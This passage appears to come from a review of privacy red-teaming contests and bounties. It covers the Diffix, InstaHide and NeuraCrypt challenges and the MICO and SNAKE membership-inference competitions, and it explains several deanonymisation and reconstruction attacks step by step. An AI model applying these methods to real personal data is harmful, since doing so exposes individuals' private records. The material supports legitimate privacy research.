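One difficulty was that the record used to predict a person's risk of infection also described some of that person's contacts. The same individual could therefore appear in many people's records, and a guarantee for one record protects that individual less. With δ = 0, a hypothetical ε of 10 per record would become an ε of 500 for someone whose data affected 50 records. The other difficulty was that few people became infected. Infected people provide the most information and tend to cause the largest changes in the model during training, but DP-SGD applies the same limit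 to every example's influence.

Experiments by Aerni and colleagues give this choice some support, since DP-SGD with an ε in the thousands protected images better than the other empirical defences did. But they tested neural networks trained on images, so their results don't establish whether the noise protected the residents in the pandemic data. Several red teams tested that but didn't publish their results.

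The scoring also affects how attractive a weak guarantee is. Suppose stronger noise would gain a team five of the 35 privacy points but lose it eight of the 20 accuracy points. The team would score three points lower for giving a better guarantee. If the judges valued formal guarantees more, the same noise could win the contest. Only the judges' unpublished scores would show which case was closer to the truth. The reasons Liu and Smith give for their choice are the system's protection and usefulness, and nothing suggests that they tried to hide the weakness of the guarantee.

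Weak noise may also reduce the benefit of federated learning. In Liu and Smith's method, each district k trains its own weights wₖ to minimise

(prediction error in district k) + (λ/2) · ‖wₖ − w̄‖²

where w̄ is the average of all districts' weights and λ sets how strongly each district must stay close to that average. With λ = 0, every district trains alone. Sharing helps partly because the random noise of different districts cancels out in the average. Liu and Smith found in a simpler experiment that the gain from partial sharing was larger with privacy noise than without it. With very little noise there is less to cancel. This might help explain why ETH SRI found the pandemic systems no better than local models, although it is not known whether it examined this one.

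### What attackers gain from breaking a system

Attackers have incentives too. Forty of the 100 points for a red-team report depended on how completely the attack worked, so a team had more to gain from a major leak than from careful evidence that a system was sound. In the UK challenge, the final score was an average over the assigned systems, so a team given well-built systems could score lower than an equally skilled team given weak ones.

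Dekoninck and Dimitrov warn that a red team whose only aim is to break a system develops the same kind of bias as the designers, and is less careful about where its numbers come from. For example, a report that an attack on Visa Research's system guessed 82% of the flags correctly would alarm anyone who did not know that always answering "normal" is right just as often.

The requirement for reproducible code and the 30 points for realism partly countered this bias. DrivenData announced that the British prizes would reward "success and rigor". A successful attack is also easier to check than a failed one, because the judges can rerun it on new records but cannot test attacks that nobody thought of.

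Attackers who can choose their target may prefer an easy one, and a defence that few people attack looks stronger than it is. In MIDST, a later contest on synthetic data, attackers preferred one of the available models. The UK–US organisers avoided this problem by assigning the systems. In the VoicePrivacy attacker contest, teams could choose, but the organisers ranked them separately for each system, so a team could also do well by attacking a system that others avoided. The choice was still not quite equal, because the software was available only for the organisers' three systems.

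### Organisers, secrecy and separate teams

Organisers decide how much effort goes into each side. The British prize pool provided £610,000 for blue teams and £90,000 for red teams, or 13% of the total. The organisers did not award the planned second and third prizes for attacks, worth £30,000 and £20,000. DrivenData lists only 13 participants for the red-team phase. Building a working system takes longer than writing a few attack reports, so equal budgets would not necessarily be better. But a defence is tested less thoroughly when few people attack it.

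The organisers can also have an interest in the outcome. According to DrivenData, the UK challenge was meant to improve federated learning and "build trust in their adoption". A contest in which every system failed badly would not serve that aim. That interest may have affected how the governments presented the results, but it does not show that the judges were biased. The VoicePrivacy organisers, by contrast, set up a contest that could discredit their own earlier measurements, and they reported that it had.

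Non-disclosure agreements make such corrections difficult. With an agreement in place, companies may share code they would otherwise keep secret, and attackers cannot publish a flaw before the designers can fix it. But the American agreement still applied after the contest ended, so other researchers could not use ETH SRI's attacks on new systems or find out which designs had resisted them. The VoicePrivacy attackers published descriptions of their methods, so future designers can test against them.

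The UK rules also barred anyone associated with an active blue team from joining a red team. Otherwise, a blue team could have improved its ranking by attacking its rivals and exaggerating their faults. But the rule also excluded the people who had spent months thinking about how to solve the same tasks. A blue team could withdraw by 2 December 2022 to let its members become attackers, but it then gave up its chance of a prize for its own system.

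### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Prizes for breaking security systems are much older than these challenges. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in the December issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that such contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security. Companies would offer money to anyone who could break their product, then call the product secure when nobody claimed the money. Schneier compared this to offering $10,000 to the first burglar who steals a book from his house. The book might still be there at the end because no competent burglar heard about the offer.

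One of his three reasons is that the rules are usually unfair. Many companies published an encrypted message without explaining how their method worked, and counted only a full decryption as success. The designers of FEAL, a 1980s encryption method, held such a contest. Nobody won it, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

The UK–US challenge largely avoided this fault, because red teams had extensive access and could report theoretical weaknesses as well as working attacks. The VoicePrivacy attackers also knew how their targets worked, but their score depended only on the equal error rate (EER), so an attack that identified a few speakers with certainty and learned nothing about the rest would have scored badly.

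Schneier's next objection is that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a system, they may all try the same thing, and they may not be competent. The objection applies to the UK–US challenge because the public does not know which teams attacked which system or how long they spent on it. VoicePrivacy reduces the problem by running the same standard attack on every system, which guarantees a minimum level of testing. But the 2025 results show how much weaker the standard attack can be than the best one available.

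Finally, Schneier argues that prizes are poor incentives. At his 1998 rate of $125 an hour for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work. At the same rate, ETH SRI's $60,000 prize would pay for 480 hours, less than two weeks for each of its seven members, who could not know in advance that they would win. Money alone therefore probably would not have attracted such a team. Schneier expects good analysts to prefer work that pays reliably or that they can publish, and the non-disclosure agreement limited what the red teams could publish. The VoicePrivacy contest offered its attackers an academic reward. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*) promised five top-ranked teams an invitation to present their work at a major signal processing conference, and 41 teams registered.

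Schneier's objections concern contests in which nobody succeeds, and they do little to weaken the evidence from a successful attack. He also allows exceptions, including a prize that he and his colleagues offered for the best criticism of Twofish, their own encryption method. They had published the method in full and did not define in advance what a winning analysis would look like. The red-team prizes in the UK–US challenge were similar, since they rewarded the best reports even if no system failed completely. Schneier prefers to base trust in a system on how much competent analysis it has received, usually over years, and by that measure two or three weeks of attacks are only a beginning.

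### Hiders and seekers

The Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge, held in 2020 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, scored defenders and attackers against each other. The defenders, called "hiders", turned intensive-care records from Amsterdam into synthetic data, and the attackers, called "seekers", tried to work out which patients' records the hiders had used (Jordon, Jarrett and colleagues, *Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge*, 2021). The seekers had the original records and the synthetic ones, and a seeker's score was the share of correct answers. If the hiders used half of the patients' records, guessing would score about 0.5.

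A hider could defeat every seeker by publishing random numbers, so the synthetic data also had to be useful. The test compared a model trained on the real data with one trained on the synthetic data, using real records that neither had seen. The model trained on synthetic data could have up to five times the error of the other, which is a generous limit for medical data. For example, if the first model's predictions of a patient's blood pressure were typically wrong by 4 units, the second's could be wrong by 20 and still pass.

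Wang, Wang and Srivastava (2021) entered as hiders and, in *Protecting User Data Privacy with Adversarial Perturbations*, compared their method with three others. They judged each method by the highest score any of the nine seekers achieved against it. This is stricter than averaging over seekers, because one good attack is enough to expose a hider.

| Method | Usefulness tests passed for predicting missing values | Highest seeker score |
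|---|---|---|
| Specially trained noise (Wang and colleagues) | 10 of 10 | 0.504 |
| TimeGAN, which generates new patients | 6 of 10 | 0.505 |
| Ordinary random noise | 8 of 10 | 0.573 |
| Noise selected by a genetic algorithm | 8 of 10 | 0.632 |

In a hider team's preliminary results, specially trained noise and TimeGAN protected the patients about equally well by this measure, and the trained noise kept more of the data's usefulness. These results are not the official ranking, so they do not establish which kind of hider was best in the contest.

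Wang and colleagues' method publishes each real patient's record with a small amount of noise added, designed to make a neural network mistake the patient for someone else. A seeker who knew this could measure the distance between records instead of using a neural network. If the noise is as small as Wang and colleagues describe, each published record should be much closer to its original than to any other patient's record, and the seeker could probably identify most of the patients. The score of 0.504 shows that nine seekers failed against the method, but an attack designed for it might well succeed.

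## Defences whose authors invited attack: Diffix, InstaHide and NeuraCrypt

Outside organisers chose the tasks and the data in the contests described so far. Between 2017 and 2021, three groups of designers published challenges for their own defences. The defences were Diffix, a commercial database system, and InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, two methods of encoding images. Attackers succeeded against all three, but the designers and their critics did not always agree on what the attacks had broken.

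### Diffix, a database that answers with sticky noise

Aircloak, a German startup, developed Diffix with Paul Francis's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Diffix sits between an analyst and a database of personal records. The analyst asks for a count, such as the number of loans with status C among customers numbered 2000 to 3000, and Diffix returns it with a small random error. Under differential privacy, every answer weakens the guarantee, so the data holder must limit the number of questions or add more noise. Diffix allowed unlimited questions with little noise. Francis, Probst Eide and Munz promised in *Diffix* to "break new ground in the utility/privacy trade-off".

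Aircloak advertised Diffix's answers as anonymous in the legal sense, meaning that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not apply to them. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, quote the company's report that CNIL, the French data protection authority, had confirmed "GDPR-level anonymity". Francis (2017) was more cautious in a talk that June. According to his slides, CNIL had "thought about it" and saw no problem, but Diffix had changed since then, and no existing authority could evaluate it adequately. He proposed letting the public attack it. A year later he told CNIL's innovation laboratory that he avoided the word "guarantee" because Diffix was too complex for mathematical certainty (Vallet, 2018, *Paul Francis*).

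#### How the noise works

Without noise, two questions can expose one person. If an attacker asks how many status C loans customers 2000 to 3000 have, then asks again excluding customer 2744, the difference reveals whether that customer's loan has status C. Noise hides the difference, but if every answer had fresh noise, the attacker could repeat both questions many times and average the noise away.

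Diffix therefore uses "sticky" noise, which is the same whenever the question is the same. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes two layers of noise for each condition in a query, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The static layer depends only on the condition, such as "age = 37". The dynamic layer also depends on which people the whole query selects. A query with three conditions has six layers, and its total noise has a standard deviation of √6, about 2.4. Diffix also suppresses answers about groups of fewer than about four people and rejects many kinds of query, including any that use OR.

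#### The terms of the bounty

The first Diffix bounty ran from December 2017 to May 2018. *Procedures and Rules for Phase 1 of the Diffix Bounty Program* (Francis, 2018) offered between $100 and $5,000 per attack, from a total of $15,000. Attackers received a description of the system, unlimited queries and complete copies of five real datasets, so that they could check their results. They agreed to keep a successful attack secret until Aircloak had a defence in place, but for no more than 12 months.

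The prize depended on two scores. The first measured how much an attacker's claims improved on a statistical guess:

κ = 100 · (C − S) / (100 − S)

Here C is the percentage of the attacker's claims that are right, and S is the percentage that guessing would get right. If 90% of the people in a database share a postal code and an attacker names the right code 95% of the time, κ is only 50, because guessing would already be right 90% of the time. The second score, α = L / (P + 1), compared the number of values learned (L) with the number the attacker knew beforehand (P). An attacker normally had to make at least 200 claims.

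These rules defined the attacker's access and the criteria for success far more precisely than the phrase "GDPR-level anonymity" did. They also cited Schneier's essay against cracking contests. Francis wrote that a lack of successful attacks would not show that none were possible, but he defended the bounty as a way to find faults in a system too complex to prove secure.

Thirty-five people asked for accounts, and the attackers sent over 30 million queries. Two attacks succeeded. One was Cohen and Nissim's, and the other was apparently a membership inference attack on location data by Pyrgelis and colleagues, which Gadotti and colleagues describe. It correctly detected 50 of the 62 people whose movements were in the protected dataset. It needed about 32,000 queries and the person's complete movements.

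### Reconstructing the loans table

Cohen and Nissim's attack combines many slightly wrong answers to infer secret values. Suppose each of three customers has a secret value, which is 1 if their loan has status C and 0 otherwise. An attacker asks how many status C loans customers 1 and 2 have, then customers 2 and 3, then customers 1 and 3, and receives the answers 1, 1 and 3. The last answer must be wrong because it covers only two customers. If the secret values are 1, 0 and 1, the correct answers are 1, 1 and 2, so the total error is 1. Every other combination of values gives a total error of at least 3. The attacker concludes that customers 1 and 3 have status C loans.

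Trying every combination is impossible for 73 customers, because there are 2⁷³ of them. Cohen and Nissim instead let each unknown value xᵢ lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to minimise

Σ | a_q − Σ xᵢ |

where a_q is Diffix's answer to question q, and the inner sum covers the customers whom the question selects. They then rounded each xᵢ to 0 or 1.

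The attack needs queries that select many different, nearly random groups of customers. Listing the customers in each group would have added noise for every customer on the list. Cohen and Nissim avoided this by using a single arithmetic condition. In one version, the query multiplies the customer number by 2, raises the result to the power 0.7 and keeps the customer if the third decimal digit is below 5. Customer 2000 gives 332.232 and is in the group, while customer 2001 gives 332.348 and is not. Changing the multiplier, the power and the digit produced 3,500 different queries.

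Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They targeted four ranges of customer numbers, with 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and recovered the secret value correctly for all 455 loans, even though Diffix's noise had a standard deviation of 4. In simulations with 100 loans and the same noise, the attack reached 95% accuracy with about 1,150 queries, and a laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

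The attack required unlimited questions, arithmetic on the customer numbers and a complete list of the numbers in use within the range. An attacker without the list can use the same method to find most of those numbers. In a simulation covering 100 possible numbers, the method detected 11 of the 12 in use and wrongly reported none of the others.

#### Aircloak's changes and the second bounty

Aircloak confirmed that the attack achieved the best possible scores, and it restricted Diffix's query language. Diffix now marks a column as "isolating" if at least 80% of its values each belong to only one person, and analysts can no longer do arithmetic on such a column.

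Francis (2021), in *Procedures and Rules for the 2020 Diffix Bounty Program*, changed how prizes were calculated for a second bounty in 2020. In that bounty, Dick, Joseph and Schutzman got around the new restriction and attacked records of New York taxi rides. The latitude where a ride began did not count as isolating, partly because many rows recorded it as zero. But among about 450 rides of certain lengths, every latitude was different, and the last digits were practically random. The attackers used the latitude just as Cohen and Nissim had used the customer number, and learned with over 95% accuracy whether a passenger had paid by card or in cash. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) also describes an extension that recovered social security numbers one digit at a time and got about 90% of them entirely right.

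Both attacks had used arithmetic inside rounding functions to select their groups, and Aircloak responded by banning it. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues praise the company's openness but argue that an attacker may find other sources of randomness in the data, so the cycle of attack and repair may never end.

A theorem that Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 supports this objection. If the noise is much smaller than √n for a database of n people, an attacker with enough suitable questions can recover nearly all of the database. For 142 loans, √n is about 12, three times Diffix's noise. Aircloak's changes made suitable questions harder to write, but did not add the noise or the limit on questions that would rule out the attack in general.

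### Getting information from the noise

Gadotti and colleagues attacked Diffix outside the bounty. They noticed that the dynamic noise depends on which people a query selects, so the noise contains information about those people.

Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postal area and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks two questions:

1. How many people in the area do not have HIV?
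2. How many people in the area who are not 37 do not have HIV?

If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him, so both questions select the same people. The noise for the shared conditions is then identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, leaving only the noise for "not 37". If Bob does not have HIV, the first question selects one more person than the second, so the true difference is 1 and the dynamic noise does not cancel. For an attacker who knows k identifying details, the difference between the two answers has a variance of 2 in the first case and 2k + 2 in the second, which is 12 when the attacker knows five details.

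One difference is weak evidence, and repeating the questions does not help because the noise is sticky. The first version of the attack got a few more differences by removing other known details one at a time. On four real or realistic datasets, it was right for only 64% to 69% of the people it could single out.

The second version, which Gadotti and colleagues call a cloning attack, adds conditions that change the noise but not the people selected. In a database of adults, for example, "age is not 15" excludes nobody. The attacker asks ten such pairs of questions and measures how much the differences between the paired answers vary. Differences such as 1, 1, 2, 1 mean that Bob's record was in neither count and he has HIV, while differences such as 4, −3, 0, 6 mean that he does not. The attacker also checks whether the known details are likely to identify the target well enough, and tries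 another selection if they aren't.

| Dataset | Details known about each person | Correct, where the attack made a prediction | Correct, of all people tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit applications | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Census (US, larger) | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The third row is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker would rarely know 40 details about a stranger. In the credit data, however, six details were enough to infer the secret correctly for 93% of people. The attack worked about equally well when Gadotti and colleagues replaced the secret in the Adult data with coin flips, so it does not depend on secrets being predictable. It took a median of 304 questions per person. A version that used at most 32 questions made predictions for only 55.4% of people, but 91.7% of those predictions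 were correct. A limit on questions would therefore have to be very strict to stop the attack.

Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own reimplementation of Diffix, based on Aircloak's description. Aircloak accepted that the first version of the attack was real but said it was impractical because real datasets rarely met its conditions. The success rates of 64% to 69% give some support to this objection, but the later cloning attack largely overcomes it.

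Gadotti and colleagues added that the existence of an attack, practical or not, contradicted the European standard for anonymisation. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because the legal test is which means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use, and people can disagree about that. Cohen and Nissim had made their attack work on a commercial product because companies could dismiss a purely theoretical attack as irrelevant to the law.

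Despite its reply, Aircloak restricted the conditions that the cloning attack needs. *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021), which describes a later version of Diffix, lets an analyst exclude a value such as "age 15" only if it is among the 200 most common in its column and at least ten people have it. Range conditions no longer produce noise that depends on the people selected. The specification also lists many known attacks and a defence for each.

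*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes the next version, which went further and removed much of the query language. Diffix thus survived the attacks, but users lost the freedom to ask almost anything, which had set Diffix apart from differential privacy. Development had by then moved from the company to a project called Open Diffix. In 2023, Francis and colleagues introduced SynDiffix, which uses the same ideas to produce synthetic data.

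### InstaHide: mixed images with flipped signs

Machine-learning researchers have also looked for ways to disguise training data so that others can train models on it without being able to read it. Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed one in *InstaHide* (2020). A hospital, for example, would encode its images before sharing them, and a developer would train an ordinary model on the encodings. The designers claimed that recovering the original images would take too much computation to be practical.

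The method starts with pixel values between −1 for black and 1 for white:

1. Take a private image and several others, some of them private and some from a large public collection.
2. Add them together with random weights that sum to 1, as in a multiple exposure.
3. For each pixel, flip a coin and reverse the sign of the value if it lands heads.

The owner chooses new images, weights and signs for every encoding. The result looks like random noise. The designers argued that identifying the images in a mixture resembles finding a few items in a long list that add up to a given total, which computer scientists believe is hard.

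They also published a challenge to recover 100 private images from 5,000 encodings, each combining two private images with four public ones.

#### Why the signs hide so little

Reversing a pixel's sign turns 0.4 into −0.4, which makes a light pixel dark but leaves its distance from mid-grey unchanged. An attacker can therefore remove the effect of the random flips by taking absolute values, though this also discards the original sign of each pixel in the mixture.

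Here is an example with two private images, A and B, of four pixels each and no public images:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Image B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| First mixture (60% A, 40% B) | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| First encoding, after sign flips | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second mixture (40% A, 60% B) | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
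| Second encoding, after sign flips | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

Suppose the attacker knows that both encodings contain A and B, and in what proportions. If a and b are the first pixels of the two images, then

0.6a + 0.4b = ±0.40 and 0.4a + 0.6b = ±0.20

If the two right-hand sides have the same sign, the solution is a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, or a = −0.8 and b = 0.2. If they have opposite signs, a would be 1.6 or −1.6, which is outside the permitted range. The first pixel of A is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 or −0.2 for the third pixel and 0.6 or −0.6 for the fourth.

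The second pixel could be 0.4 or 0.8, because both solutions are within the range. In a third encoding, made from equal parts of A and B, the second pixel has an absolute value of 0.15, which fits only 0.4. The attacker now knows how far every pixel of A is from mid-grey. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which helps the attacker guess which are light and which are dark.

#### Solving the challenge

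In the real challenge, the attacker does not know which encodings share an image. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved this problem first. They took the absolute values of the encodings, trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private image, and used it to compare all pairs of the 5,000 encodings, about 12.5 million in total.

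Each private image appears in about 100 encodings, which all resemble one another to some degree. Carlini and colleagues looked for these groups, one for each private image, and assigned every encoding to the two groups it fitted best. They then searched for the 100 images that best explained all 5,000 encodings together, treating the public images as noise. Not knowing the public images, which make up four of the six in each mixture, matters little because they differ from one encoding to the next while the private image stays the same.

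The attack recovered recognisable versions of all 100 private images in under an hour. The copies were imperfect, but a recognisable face or scan would still compromise a patient's privacy. The designers' hardness argument did not apply because the attackers did not need to identify the public images.

The number of comparisons rises with the square of the number of encodings. A million encodings would require 500 billion comparisons, so a large dataset would take much more computation to attack in this way. The attack also works better with many encodings of each image, so it would be less effective if the owner published only a few. These limits apply to one method of attack and do not show that a large dataset is safe.

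Carlini and colleagues also defined two attackers, one stronger than the other, against any method that encodes training examples for use by an ordinary learning algorithm. They proved that no such method can achieve privacy against the stronger attacker, and their practical attack on InstaHide succeeded even with the weaker attacker's abilities.

In one version of *InstaHide*, Huang and colleagues thank Carlini and his team for suggesting attacks, and cite their paper. InstaHide still won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, an award for innovations in information technology, in December 2020, after the attack had succeeded. Carlini objected publicly that InstaHide had no precise definition of privacy, so nobody could say what it was supposed to achieve. In 2021 Huang, Arora and colleagues tested a version of it as one of several defences for federated learning, where an attacker sees a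 model's gradients but not the encoded images. This is a much more modest use than publishing encoded private images for anyone to study. They recommended combining such defences.

### NeuraCrypt: a secret random network

Yala and colleagues proposed another encoding in *NeuraCrypt* (2021). A hospital creates a neural network with random weights, which it keeps secret. It passes all its X-rays through the network and publishes the outputs with the diagnoses. Other people can then train a model to predict the diagnosis from the encoded image. Several hospitals can contribute to the same model, each using its own secret network.

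On two standard collections of chest X-rays, models trained on the encodings performed nearly as well as models trained on the originals. Yala and colleagues tested several attacks but said that surviving them was "not sufficient to prove the privacy" of the method. They suggested that specialised attacks might do better, and published a challenge dataset to encourage people to develop them.

InstaHide makes new random choices for every encoding, whereas NeuraCrypt uses the same secret network for a hospital's entire collection, so an attacker who learns how the network encodes some images can use that knowledge to attack the others.

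Attackers in the challenge received a set of X-rays and their encodings in a different order, and had to match each X-ray to its encoding. Matching 10,000 images to their encodings at random gives one correct match on average, as it does for a set of any size, so luck can't plausibly explain a perfect result on a large set.

*NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021), by Carlini and several members of the team that had broken InstaHide, reported a perfect solution two months after the designers' paper. The attack began with an advantage of about 1% over guessing. Each probable match is an example of what the secret network does to an image, so an attacker can learn from the most likely matches to make better guesses. Repeating this and exploiting several weaknesses in NeuraCrypt's design increased the advantage to 100%.

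#### What the puzzle tested

Carlini and colleagues had solved the puzzle, but its relevance was open to dispute. NeuraCrypt is meant to let a hospital publish encodings of its X-rays while keeping the X-rays themselves private. An attacker might have X-rays of other patients but would not normally have the hospital's own. The techniques that Yala and colleagues expected to lead to better attacks, such as unsupervised translation, also work without matching originals. From this point of view, the puzzle gave the attackers an unrealistic advantage.

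The critics had two answers. First, *NeuraCrypt is not private* argues that the method also fails the formal definitions of privacy in the designers' own paper. Second, it is plausible that an attacker would have some of the originals, since patients take copies of their X-rays to other clinics and insurers may receive them too. Because NeuraCrypt publishes a diagnosis with each encoding, anyone who matches an X-ray to its encoding learns the diagnosis. This is still a smaller breach than recovering the X-rays of people the attacker knows nothing about, and solving the puzzle does not by itself prove that such a recovery is possible.

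The designers seem to have taken the matching attack seriously when they developed their next method. In 2022 Yala and colleagues proposed Syfer, which combines random layers with trained ones. They measured its privacy by the number of guesses an attacker would need to match one encoded image with its original, the same threat as in the disputed puzzle. The stronger protection reduced accuracy. X-ray classifiers scored an average of 0.78 with Syfer and 0.86 with the original images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Syfer too is an empirical defence, because the estimated number of guesses came from attacks.

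### What a precise target can settle

Diffix allows the clearest comparison because researchers attacked it both inside and outside the bounty. Cohen and Nissim met Aircloak's numerical standard. Aircloak could check every claim against the real loans, and it confirmed a perfect score. Gadotti and colleagues had no agreed standard to meet, so the argument became about whether their assumptions were realistic and what European law required. Their second attack was accurate and could target a single person with far fewer questions than it took to reconstruct a whole range of customers, but Aircloak did not make an equally clear admission.

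The InstaHide and NeuraCrypt puzzles were even easier to judge because each had one correct answer. They also quickly attracted skilled attackers without large cash prizes, which fits Schneier's view that good analysts prefer work they can publish.

But a precise target is useful only if it matches the privacy claim. If NeuraCrypt's designers had stated beforehand that the method must protect patients even from someone who holds copies of their X-rays, the solution to their challenge would have refuted that claim immediately. If they had ruled out such an attacker, they would have had no reason to set the challenge. The result of InstaHide's challenge was harder to dispute because the attackers saw only what a real recipient of the encodings would see, and recovered what the method was meant to hide.

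## Contests to detect training records: MICO, SNAKE and MIDST

Three contests between 2022 and 2025 tested membership inference, and their answers were as clear-cut as those of the InstaHide and NeuraCrypt puzzles. Outside organisers chose the defences, and participants only attacked them. Microsoft ran MICO, researchers in France and Canada ran SNAKE, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran MIDST.

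In all three contests, the organisers pick a training method, train many models on different random parts of a dataset, and keep the lists of training records secret. For each model they publish some "challenge points", about half of which are members, meaning records the model was trained on. The rest come from the same source, so an attacker cannot score well just by recognising newer or unusual records. The attacker rates how likely each challenge point is to be a member, on a scale from 0 to 1.

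MICO and MIDST ranked attacks by their true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. Random guessing gives a TPR of 10% at that FPR, so an attack that scores 10% is no better than chance.

### How shadow models work

Nearly all the successful attacks used shadow models, which give the attacker examples with known answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the secret training data and divides them into two groups.
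2. The attacker trains a model on the first group, using the same method as the target. This is the shadow model.
3. The attacker measures how the shadow model behaves on every record in both groups, for example how large its errors are. The attacker made the division, so the right answer is known for each record.
4. After repeating this with other divisions, the attacker trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by these measurements.
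5. The attacker takes the same measurements on the target model and lets the classifier judge the challenge points.

Training many models takes a lot of computing time, so the organisers of MICO and MIDST supplied shadow models along with their training data. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023), training the 2,400 models for MICO took about 600 hours on graphics processors, and none of the winners trained additional models.

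### MICO: classifiers with and without differential privacy

MICO ran from November 2022 to January 2023 and had four tracks:

| Track | Data | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small images | 300 |
| Purchase-100 | Shopping records | 167 |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, used to adapt a language model | 25 |
| DP Distinguisher | All three kinds of data | 17 |

In each of the first three tracks, participants attacked some models trained without differential privacy (DP), some trained with DP at ε = 10 and others at ε = 4. Each privacy setting had 100 shadow models, 50 models for a live leaderboard and 50 for the final ranking. The separate final set reduced selection bias from teams tuning their attacks on the leaderboard.

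An anonymous participant, tianjian10, won all four tracks with an adapted version of LiRA, the attack that Aerni and colleagues later used on empirical defences. As expected, the models without DP were the easiest to attack and those with ε = 4 the hardest. Microsoft's announcement gives this order but no winning scores, so it does not show how much DP helped. The scores could hardly have refuted the guarantees anyway, because at an FPR of 10% the audit inequality sets no useful limit on the TPR once ε exceeds about 2.3.

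Participants had white-box access, but most, including the winner, used only the models' outputs. In the DP Distinguisher track, Microsoft also revealed every training record except the challenge points. This put participants close to the powerful attacker assumed in DP theory, but the winner did not use the extra information and nobody took second place. The attacks in MICO were therefore weaker than its rules allowed, and Microsoft saw much room for better ones.

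### SNAKE: synthetic data from a population survey

SNAKE tested synthetic data made with differential privacy. Its organisers thought that earlier contests had given attackers too little time and too many different targets (Allard, Béziaud and Gambs, 2023, *The Snake challenge*). The attacks in the Hide-and-Seek challenge, for example, had done no better than guessing. The organisers therefore planned a contest of about three months on three published generators, PrivBayes, PATE-GAN and MST. MST grew out of the winning entry in NIST's 2018 contest.

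The data came from the US Current Population Survey and covered 201,279 people in 77,111 households, with 15 attributes such as age, state, occupation and family income. Each generator received about 10,000 randomly chosen people and the members of some of the target households, all of which had at least five people. Participants had to decide which target households were included.

The attackers knew the complete records of each target household, the entire dataset from which the organisers had drawn the training records, and the generator's code and settings, including ε. They did not know which records the generator had used or the random numbers that produced its noise.

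#### The winning attack

Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) describe their winning attack in *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes*. It extends DOMIAS, an earlier method that compares how common a type of record is in the synthetic data and in the wider population. If farmers in their seventies make up 0.3% of the synthetic records but only 0.2% of the population, the ratio is 1.5, and a farmer of that age is more likely than average to have been in the training data.

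With 15 attributes, hardly any two people match on everything, so the attacker needs to know which combinations to compare. MST measures how often the values of certain pairs of attributes occur together, adds noise, and generates records that fit the noisy results. Golob and colleagues ran MST 50 times on random samples of the population and counted how often it chose each pair. If it chose age and income in 48 of the 50 runs, it had probably also measured them in the secret data. They then gave each record r the score

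Λ(r) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(r) / bᵢ(r)

where sᵢ(r) is the share of synthetic records with the same values as r for pair i, bᵢ(r) is the share in the population data, and wᵢ is how often MST chose that pair in the trial runs. They converted the scores into probabilities and averaged them over each household.

MST's choices were easy to predict. It uses 14 of the 105 possible attribute pairs at a time, and only 22 different pairs appeared in 200 trial runs at four values of ε. The attack on PrivBayes works the same way, but with combinations that can include more than two attributes.

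As Golob and colleagues use it, SNAKE's success measure is (TPR − FPR + 1) / 2, with more weight on confident answers. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| Generator | Team | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | Golob and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MST | Second team | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| MST | Third team | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
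| PrivBayes | Golob and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| PrivBayes | Second team | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| PrivBayes | Third team | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The winning team's attack on PrivBayes at ε = 1,000 was nearly perfect, but the next-best score among the top three teams was 0.55. Without the winning team, PrivBayes would have looked almost safe at that setting.

The scores at ε = 1 probably overstate the leakage, since each comes from a single synthetic dataset. When Golob and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, their attack averaged only 0.56 on MST and 0.53 on PrivBayes at that setting. At ε = 1,000 the averages were 0.77 and 0.96, close to the contest results.

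All of these scores are consistent with the generators' guarantees. For one person, ε = 1 would limit the score to about 0.73. But the guarantee is for single records. For a household of five it weakens to ε = 5, which allows a score of about 0.99. An organisation that published ε = 1 without stating the unit of privacy could easily mislead a large family about its protection.

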